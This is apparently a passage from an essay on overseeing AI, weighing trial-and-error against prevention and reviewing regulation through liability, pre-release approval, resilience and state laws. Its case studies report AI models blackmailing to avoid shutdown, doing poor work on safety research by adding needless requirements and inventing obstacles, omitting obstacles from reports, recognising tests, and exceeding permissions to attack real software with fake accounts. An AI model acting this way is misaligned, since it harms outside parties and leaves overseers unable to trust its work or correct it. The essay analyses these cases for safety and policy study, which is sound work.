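In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the software from reporting errors, so customers have as much trouble as before but the executive no longer sees it. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models, creates the same incentive. It makes a model more likely to produce outputs that human judges approve of, which removes faults the judges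 notice and rewards faults they miss. One system that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, so that it appeared to a human observer to be grasping it.

Overseers may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly and shares the plans without thinking to ask whether others could turn it into a bomb. Sometimes the relevant test takes too long. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades of widespread use to appear, so no short laboratory test could reveal it.

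Asking another AI for advice helps only if people can judge the answer. In another example, a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder. One AI tells him the powder will explode, and another says the work is a ceremony that lets people see distant places. The lord does not know enough chemistry to tell which is right.

Wentworth anticipates the reply that companies and governments hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century capabilities. His answer summarizes the objection to the optimistic reading of late enforcement. Hidden problems are sometimes discovered, as when economists noticed the banks' year-end cuts because they also had figures for the other quarters. Similarly, an overseer of AI needs some measure of behavior that training has not taught the model to satisfy.

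A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that it treats trial and error as either working or failing. The commenter argued that human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it may or may not do enough good for humanity to survive. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the visible problems without help from alignment researchers. That may be a good reason for researchers to work on something else, but it does not answer the objection, because the fixes companies make for commercial reasons could still be enough.

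*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a longer reply, imagines an extremely careful team that starts with a fairly powerful AI which mostly accepts correction, and tries to improve it step by step. It gives rough odds of 25 percent that a sudden jump in capability would ruin the attempt, 50 percent that hidden problems would, and 70 percent that confusion about the goal would. The chance of avoiding all three is

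0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11 percent.

These are guesses, and the calculation treats the three dangers as independent. The true chance of success would be higher if the same skills helped the team avoid all of them, and lower if there were other dangers. Wentworth is sure the attempt would fail, and his critic thinks it probably would.

The critic and Wentworth disagree partly about what a test can show. The critic compares the AI to an algebra student. Any one correct answer might come from cheating or luck, but a teacher who varies the questions and watches closely can eventually conclude that the student understands. Wentworth responds that people who measure something easy to observe in place of what they care about usually misunderstand how the two are related. He thinks training can select for an AI that appears to examine its own mind for problems, but not for one that actually does. Unlike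 an algebra teacher, who knows algebra, alignment researchers do not yet agree on what they are testing for.

### Training that carried over

Anthropic tested directly whether alignment training carries over from one situation to another. In 2025 its researchers had found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. That training had worked well enough for models that people mostly talked to, but it did not prepare models to act on their own.

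The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and measured how often each misbehaved in three kinds of fictional scenario, which involved blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The training text is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training examples | Tokens | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
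| The AI resists temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of these explained examples | 85 million | 1% |
| The AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet these examples did as well as the largest set of similar scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19 percent.

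They then gave the models a broader automated assessment. Training on scenarios like those in the earlier test had not reduced misbehavior on this assessment, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic's released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same weakness. Training on similar scenarios had brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

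In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's values and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results support Barak's argument, because Anthropic found a failure in a harmless setting, worked out a probable cause, and developed training that improved behavior in situations very different from the training examples. The results also confirm part of Wentworth's argument. The most obvious fix nearly removed the symptom from one test but left the wider problem in place, so a developer who looked only at that test would have thought the problem was solved.

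The experiments provide much less evidence about how models would behave once a takeover becomes possible. None of the models had that power, and Kutasov and colleagues write that they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action. In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had earlier read different documents about how they should behave. Researchers may therefore not know what a model will do in a new situation, even if they know what it learned from its last round of training.

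### Poor work on safety research

On August 20, 2026, OpenAI noticed a failure that its monitors had mostly missed. Some of its researchers had complained that GPT-6 Astra did poor work on safety research. The model added unnecessary requirements, abandoned solutions that worked, or reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher spent days on a project to evaluate sabotage by AI models without making progress, then moved quickly after switching to another model.

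OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The tasks in each pair differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. The researchers scored the work against a checklist that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items in the safety version and 16 percent in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no difference.

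Open refusals explained only a little of the gap, which was still 5 points after the researchers excluded them. The gap fell to 4.7 points when they excluded cases where Astra wrote in its reasoning that it intended to hold back, and to 0.75 points when they also excluded every case where the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This links the poor work to ethical doubts but does not prove that the doubts caused it, since the tasks that raise doubts may differ in other ways.

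OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or strategically obstruct safety research, and thinks the simplest explanation is excessive caution. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by 50 percent. Many of the tasks were uncomfortable, such as training a model to avoid monitoring, and an open refusal might have been reasonable. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also found a grader that in some tests rated quiet underperformance above either refusing or doing the whole task, but could not establish that the grader caused the gap.

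According to OpenAI's report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, most of the sessions that first worried researchers contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors did not flag them as misconduct. Marcus Williams, who explained the results for OpenAI, called this an example of how misalignment may become harder to detect as developers remove its visible forms. Wentworth had predicted this four years earlier. Soares took the finding as a sign that researchers do not know what is happening inside their models and should back off.

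Soares concludes more than this evidence supports. The episode fits Barak's view in one important way, because the tendency appeared in a model that could not do catastrophic harm, and people noticed and measured it. But the model's less capable predecessor had shown no sign of the tendency, and people noticed it partly because another model did the work properly. If every available model had underperformed in the same way, the researchers might have concluded that the projects were difficult.

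This fault also differed from most product faults in the work it slowed down, which was the search for faults in AI. A larger version of the same tendency could lengthen the enforcement lag for every other problem.

### Replays of an attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and some safeguards were turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions against real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

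The institute then recreated the exercise as a simulation, so that its researchers could repeat it without involving real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

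When Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of them, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays too, but they said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

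Both could be true, and the replays cannot easily separate them. An invented example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that a new model is safe. A safe model always behaves well in the test, while an unsafe one behaves well 20 percent of the time if it does not recognize the test and 95 percent of the time if it does. After seeing good behavior, the assessor can be about 83 percent confident that the model is safe if an unsafe model would not have recognized the test, but only 51 percent confident if it would have, which is barely more than before the test.

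Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat a model's bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that it believes it is in a simulation. The model may be wrong about that, as Mythos 5 was in July.

OpenAI's models are also showing more awareness of tests. Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra before its release, concluded that this greatly weakened the evidence from its tests. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in November OpenAI found even more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. The GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

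The mock-dictator argument already applies to some extent, long before any model can take over. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test than when it believes its actions are real, and developers have had to judge improvements without knowing how large that difference is.

Two tests of the same pair of OpenAI models gave conflicting evidence on whether the company had learned from the summer's attack on Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards used in public products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But in simulated networks built by the UK institute, Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.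 Astra attacked much less often when the instructions stated that anything not listed was off limits.

The tests differed in their tasks and instructions, so the figures are not directly comparable. They do show that a perfect score on a test based on OpenAI's last incident did not guarantee that Astra would respect limits elsewhere. The UK institute found the remaining problem in a simulation, where an attack harmed nobody and OpenAI could still change the model. This is the kind of learning Barak expects. It was possible because Astra attacked during the test, whereas a model waiting for a better opportunity would have had reason to hold back.

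## Overseeing AI when some losses could not be recovered

Tests on weak AI models leave doubt about how powerful ones will behave, so overseers have to decide which failures to prevent and which to correct after they happen. Regulators and scholars faced the same choice over nuclear power, chemicals and genetic engineering in the 1970s and 1980s.

### The case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies become safer mainly by making mistakes and overcoming them. Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he defended this view in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to the journal American Scientist. First versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and they improve because people find the faults. A rule against any trial that might go wrong would have stopped the steam engine.

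Prevention also uses up resources. Proving that a new technology will do no harm requires ruling out one hypothetical danger after another. Small firms cannot afford this, so large organizations take over, and they tend to respond to danger in similar ways to one another. When something unexpected happens, they may all fail together, and society has already spent the money it needs to respond. Wildavsky put more trust in resilience, the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur.

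He did not want to rely on resilience alone. He would have guarded against the most likely or most dangerous evils and used a variety of technologies to cope with the rest. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry. The same reasoning counts against letting a few AI models run most of the economy, since one fault could then affect most of the economy at once.

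A year earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had argued in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that reacting to mistakes is not enough if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. In that case, they wrote, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". This is close to Bostrom's reason for rejecting trial and error for existential risks, even though Wildavsky was a leading defender of the method.

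Even then, Wildavsky and Weiner saw a difficulty with prevention, because people can imagine an unlimited number of evils, of which only a few will happen. A society that prepares for all of them may exhaust itself to prevent those few. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky later accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but maintained that resilience is usually the better strategy. The dispute is then about which dangers to try to prevent. The case for prevention is stronger for losing control of AI than for most imagined disasters, because researchers can describe how it might happen and have seen milder versions of some of the steps.

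### Cautious steps and deliberate tests

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) ask why dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They argue that trial and error works well when the effects of errors are bearably mild and people get clear information about those effects fairly soon. Pesticides often did not meet the second condition. Convincing evidence of DDT's harm took about 25 years to accumulate.

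Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators had developed a middle way, though they had rarely applied all of it. The regulators first protected against the worst outcome, in case the danger was greater than it looked. They then tested the most important risks on purpose instead of waiting for accidents, and tightened or relaxed the precautions as they learned.

Research on gene splicing came closest to the complete method. In the mid-1970s, many people feared that bacteria with spliced genes would escape from laboratories and cause new epidemics. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, prohibited the most dangerous experiments and required containment for the others according to their risk. Researchers then simulated worst cases under controlled conditions, beginning with the strain of bacteria that most laboratories used. As the tests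 and ordinary experience proved reassuring, the NIH gradually relaxed its rules, eventually dropping all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

Nuclear power began in the same way, with buildings strong enough to contain the worst accident that engineers thought credible. By 1966 reactors had become so large that nobody could guarantee containment, so regulators concentrated on stopping errors from leading to a meltdown, for example with backup cooling systems. Testing was also harder, because a meltdown can take many courses, and even causing several deliberately would have left great uncertainty about the next. Regulators tightened the nuclear rules over time but relaxed those on gene splicing. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to gene splicing being easier to contain and test.

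AI looks more like nuclear power in both respects. OpenAI relied on sealed test environments in 2026, and its agents got out of them. Models increasingly recognize tests, which makes good results less informative. Unlike either earlier technology, AI can also search for weaknesses in its own containment. A developer can still follow the method by keeping early models away from the internet, testing the worst cases first and granting access in small steps. But it should expect to learn less from each step than the gene-splicing researchers did.

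The main objection to the middle way is that its record may owe a lot to luck. Morone and Woodhouse raise this possibility themselves, and add that some harm from chemicals might not yet have appeared. They studied only the United States, so their record excludes the leak from an American company's pesticide plant that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The method is also expensive. The nuclear industry complained that regulators overreacted to minor incidents, and Wildavsky thought regulators should demand only changes essential for safety.

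Morone and Woodhouse were too pessimistic about international action against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and this matters for AI. They considered such action necessary but improbable. In 1987, before their book appeared, governments agreed to phase out such chemicals under the Montreal Protocol.

### The value of keeping options open

An example shows why it is valuable to be able to reverse a decision. Suppose an AI system yields a benefit of 10 now. There is a 70 percent chance that it is safe and will yield another 10 later, and a 30 percent chance that it is dangerous and will cause a loss of 100 later. The developer will learn whether it is safe before the later period begins.

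| Choice | Now | Later, if safe | Later, if dangerous | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy with no way back | 10 | 10 | −100 | −13 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Deploy, and withdraw in time if dangerous | 10 | 10 | 0 | 17 |

The first total is 10 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −13. Waiting loses the early benefit but avoids the disaster, so it is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. A deployment that the developer can withdraw in time also avoids the disaster but keeps the early benefit, so it is worth 10 + 7 = 17.

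*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this idea to environmental economics, where the irreversible step might be clearing a forest. Economists call the gain from waiting for information "quasi-option value". *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of the best choice that commits the decision-maker immediately. In the example, the best such choice is never to deploy, which is worth 0, so the quasi-option value is 7.

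The concept matters most when a simple comparison of costs and benefits gives the wrong answer. If the chance of danger is 15 percent, deploying with no way back is worth 10 + 8.5 − 15 = 3.5, which looks acceptable, but waiting is worth 8.5. If the chance is below 10 percent, deploying at once is better than waiting, even though nobody can undo it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should refuse every irreversible step. But the acceptable chance shrinks as the possible loss grows. If the later loss were 10,000 instead of 100, deploying would be better than waiting only if the chance were below 0.1 percent.

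Waiting is useful, however, only if people learn something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can get while they wait from information they can get only by going ahead. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants while the forest is still standing, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. In the example, a developer who learned nothing by waiting would later face the same gamble without the early benefit. The gamble would then have an expected value of 7 − 30 = −23, so the developer would never deploy.

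A small trial may then be the best choice. Suppose the developer deploys the system at a tenth of full size, and the benefit and harm shrink in proportion. The trial yields 1 now. If the system is safe, the developer then deploys it fully and gains 10. If it is dangerous, the harm is only 10. The expected total is 1 + 7 − 3 = 5. But if even a tenth-size trial could do the full harm of 100, the expected total is 1 + 7 − 30 = −22.

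The case for learning through small releases therefore depends on whether smaller trials do less harm. A chatbot that gives bad advice usually does less harm in a smaller trial because fewer users receive the advice. But having fewer users may not reduce the harm from an AI system that can copy itself or break into other computers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers.

The figure of 17 for a reversible deployment also depends on withdrawal never failing. If it fails with probability *f*, the value is 17 − 30*f*, so deploying is better than waiting only when *f* is below one third. With a possible loss of 10,000, *f* would have to be below about one in 300. Given that OpenAI failed to act on its June alert, a developer would need much better procedures to justify that much confidence that withdrawal would work.

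Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids spending that governments cannot recover but allows more warming. Delaying AI might lead to the deaths of patients whom better medicine would have saved. It might also let a less careful developer take the lead. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a related tension, which scholars have recognized since the 1970s, between the conditions for knowing a technology's risks and the conditions for controlling them. If a society waits for better knowledge while others deploy the technology, it may have less control by the time it knows enough.

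### The limits of liability

Robin Hanson relies partly on liability law to keep AI developers careful. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Lawmakers don't need to know which precautions those are, and the company usually knows more about its own product than they do.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when this fails. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run. His *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) examines cases where the harm exceeds what the injurer owns.

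Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected payment is $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on a precaution that would remove the risk, although the precaution would be worth up to $100 billion to society. Insurance increases the amount available to victims, but only up to the policy's limit.

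A terminal loss is the extreme case, because no court would remain to hear a claim. The developer's owners would suffer too, which gives them a reason to be careful that does not depend on the law. But they would bear a tiny share of the total harm while keeping much of the profit from taking the risk.

Liability can also fail for smaller losses if nobody sues. Few people in Germany, for example, would have gone to court over their €120 share of the cum-ex losses. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI companies do not bear the cost of harm spread across society, such as damage to political institutions, and that competition pushes them to put performance before safety.

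Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that it is generally best to use liability and safety rules together. Liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent harm when they escape being sued or cannot pay, and regulators make mistakes because they know too little about the risk. For AI, this suggests using liability for damage like that at Hugging Face, where the victim is easy to identify and the company responsible could pay. Larger dangers need rules that apply before the harm occurs.

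Kolt proposes that regulators give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare the costs and benefits of such rules. The objection in Wildavsky's letter is that a proper risk assessment already accounts for how bad each outcome would be, so adding caution afterwards counts the same danger twice. In the example above, the −100 is already part of the calculation. Extra weight makes sense only as a correction for a known error, and Kolt does identify one, people's tendency to overlook rare disasters or dismiss risks they cannot quantify.

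### Approval before release

A government can also forbid the sale of a product until the maker has shown that it is safe enough, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defines this kind of regulation as one in which the company must run experiments before it sells the product and the regulator can use the results to refuse permission. Companies have a strong reason to behave well, because most of their future profit depends on products that still need approval. They also test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is usually higher than their own.

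Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power over drugs, explains why this works for medicines. A drug is a specific molecule, and the regulator knows which company is developing it and can observe the trials. Doctors also know what to look for, such as liver damage. Medicine took a century or more to reach that point.

AI lacks several of these conditions. Other people can adapt a model cheaply, so regulators would have to decide which versions count as new products. They would have too many models to examine carefully if they defined the term broadly, but could miss dangerous ones if they defined it narrowly. The company that uses a model may not be the one that built it. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a new model could do harm, let alone their probabilities. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, and the risks could spread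 back to the countries they left.

Some of these problems may be manageable. If the best models remain very expensive to build, regulators will have only a few developers to watch. Developers could also try to provoke dangerous behavior, much as bank regulators test whether a bank would survive a crisis. Unlike a drug trial, these tests do not require thousands of similar cases. However, Carpenter knows of no financial regulator that requires such a test before a product is released.

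Approval before sale would not have stopped the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, because a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell carried out most of it. Drug regulation also covers the research stage, since every drug under study in the United States must be approved as an investigational drug. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to get permission before testing a model's hacking skills without safeguards or giving it access to their own systems.

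Approval regulation can also make people less safe. In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, Huber warns that health and safety regulation may block changes that reduce risk, leaving people with existing hazards. In Anthropic's simulations, two newer models were much less likely than Claude Mythos 5 to take a severely harmful action. A regulator that held back the newer models while leaving Mythos 5 in use might have increased the danger. According to a summary by Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky similarly argued that banning a chemical with low toxicity and a long record of use may lead people to replace it with one they know much less about.

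This objection is strongest when a new model does the same work as an old one more safely, and much weaker when the new model's danger comes from abilities the old one lacks. A regulator could also have the power to withdraw old models, as the FDA can withdraw approved drugs.

Carpenter suggests that governments could try parts of approval regulation without creating a whole agency, since AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. If so, a mistaken rule would deprive people of some benefits for a time, while a mistaken release might be permanent. But Roberta Romano argues from the history of financial regulation that bad rules adopted after a crisis are hard to repeal. The bank regulators of 2004 are also a warning, because they had the power to stop a dangerous practice and chose to permit it.

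### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet. Electricity did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too.

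Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like this make users cautious, which gives institutions time to adapt. After automated trading apparently contributed to the 2010 stock market "flash crash", the authorities introduced new limits on trading, including circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its main harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

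Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs defenses that work even when a model is misaligned or misused. They regard alignment as only one of these defenses, and resilience as the most neglected.

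Resilience has a clear advantage when nobody knows how large the danger is. Offline backups, well-defended networks and hospitals that can work without AI all let society absorb more damage. They also protect people's ability to detect and repair a failure. Society might then recover from a loss that would otherwise have been terminal. This argument holds whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

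But resilience works after a failure, so it cannot help if the failure leaves nobody able to respond. The expectation of slow adoption is also less reassuring than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks, like the benefits, come mainly from using AI in the world rather than developing it. But the intrusions of 2026 happened during development, and the agents did not need Hugging Face to adopt them to attack it.

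Resilience is expensive as well, and the company that pays for it receives only a small part of the benefit. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies therefore invest too little in it. Their safety policies detail when they will test a model or delay its release, but include much less about how they would work with governments and other companies if prevention failed. Mengesha still considers prevention the most valuable approach to existential risk, but even prevention that works 99 percent of the time will sometimes fail. Nuclear safety and public health authorities learned to coordinate over decades of practice, and AI failures may be too severe and fast for people to learn that way.

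Mengesha proposes a public register of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as one in which a model copies itself out of a company but cannot improve itself. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the register would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might have to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

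With an agreed procedure in place during the July breach, Hugging Face could have known whom to call, and its investigators could have had access to an AI model that would not refuse to help them.

A register would not have made OpenAI notice sooner, though, and having a plan on file does not guarantee that a company will act. Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague. Precise commitments limit their freedom in a crisis, and a threshold set too low produces false alarms that weaken support for the whole system. Mengesha thinks a register could still be better than the current lack of coordination.

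### State laws on frontier AI

Three American states have laws that apply to developers of frontier AI, the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

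Frameworks and audits can be used before any harm occurs. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with the promises in its published framework, but the company writes those promises. An independent auditor may discover that a safeguard does not work, as Anthropic itself discovered late about its filters for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons. Audits require money and staff time, and an auditor who depends on the company for evidence may miss what the company has missed. A yearly audit can fall behind when developers release new models every few weeks, and a company that knows what the auditor will measure can game the audit.

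Incident reports and fines come after the harm. The breach of Hugging Face lasted less than three days, so even a report filed 72 hours after it began would have come too late to stop it. Reporting deadlines also don't make a developer notice an incident sooner. A fine of $1 million is tiny for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and no fine or lawsuit could recover the full cost of very large damage.

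Reports can still prevent the next failure. OpenAI's disclosure came too late to protect Hugging Face, but it led Anthropic to halt its cybersecurity tests and discover its own models' intrusions. If every developer reported incidents promptly, others could look for the same fault before it did more damage. But early reports will contain mistakes, as Anthropic's first explanation of its intrusions did, and may reveal weaknesses to attackers before anyone has fixed them.

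None of these reporting, publication or audit requirements lets a regulator block a release or a dangerous internal test. The developer still decides whether to proceed, and though it may know the most about the model, it would bear only a small part of a very large loss.
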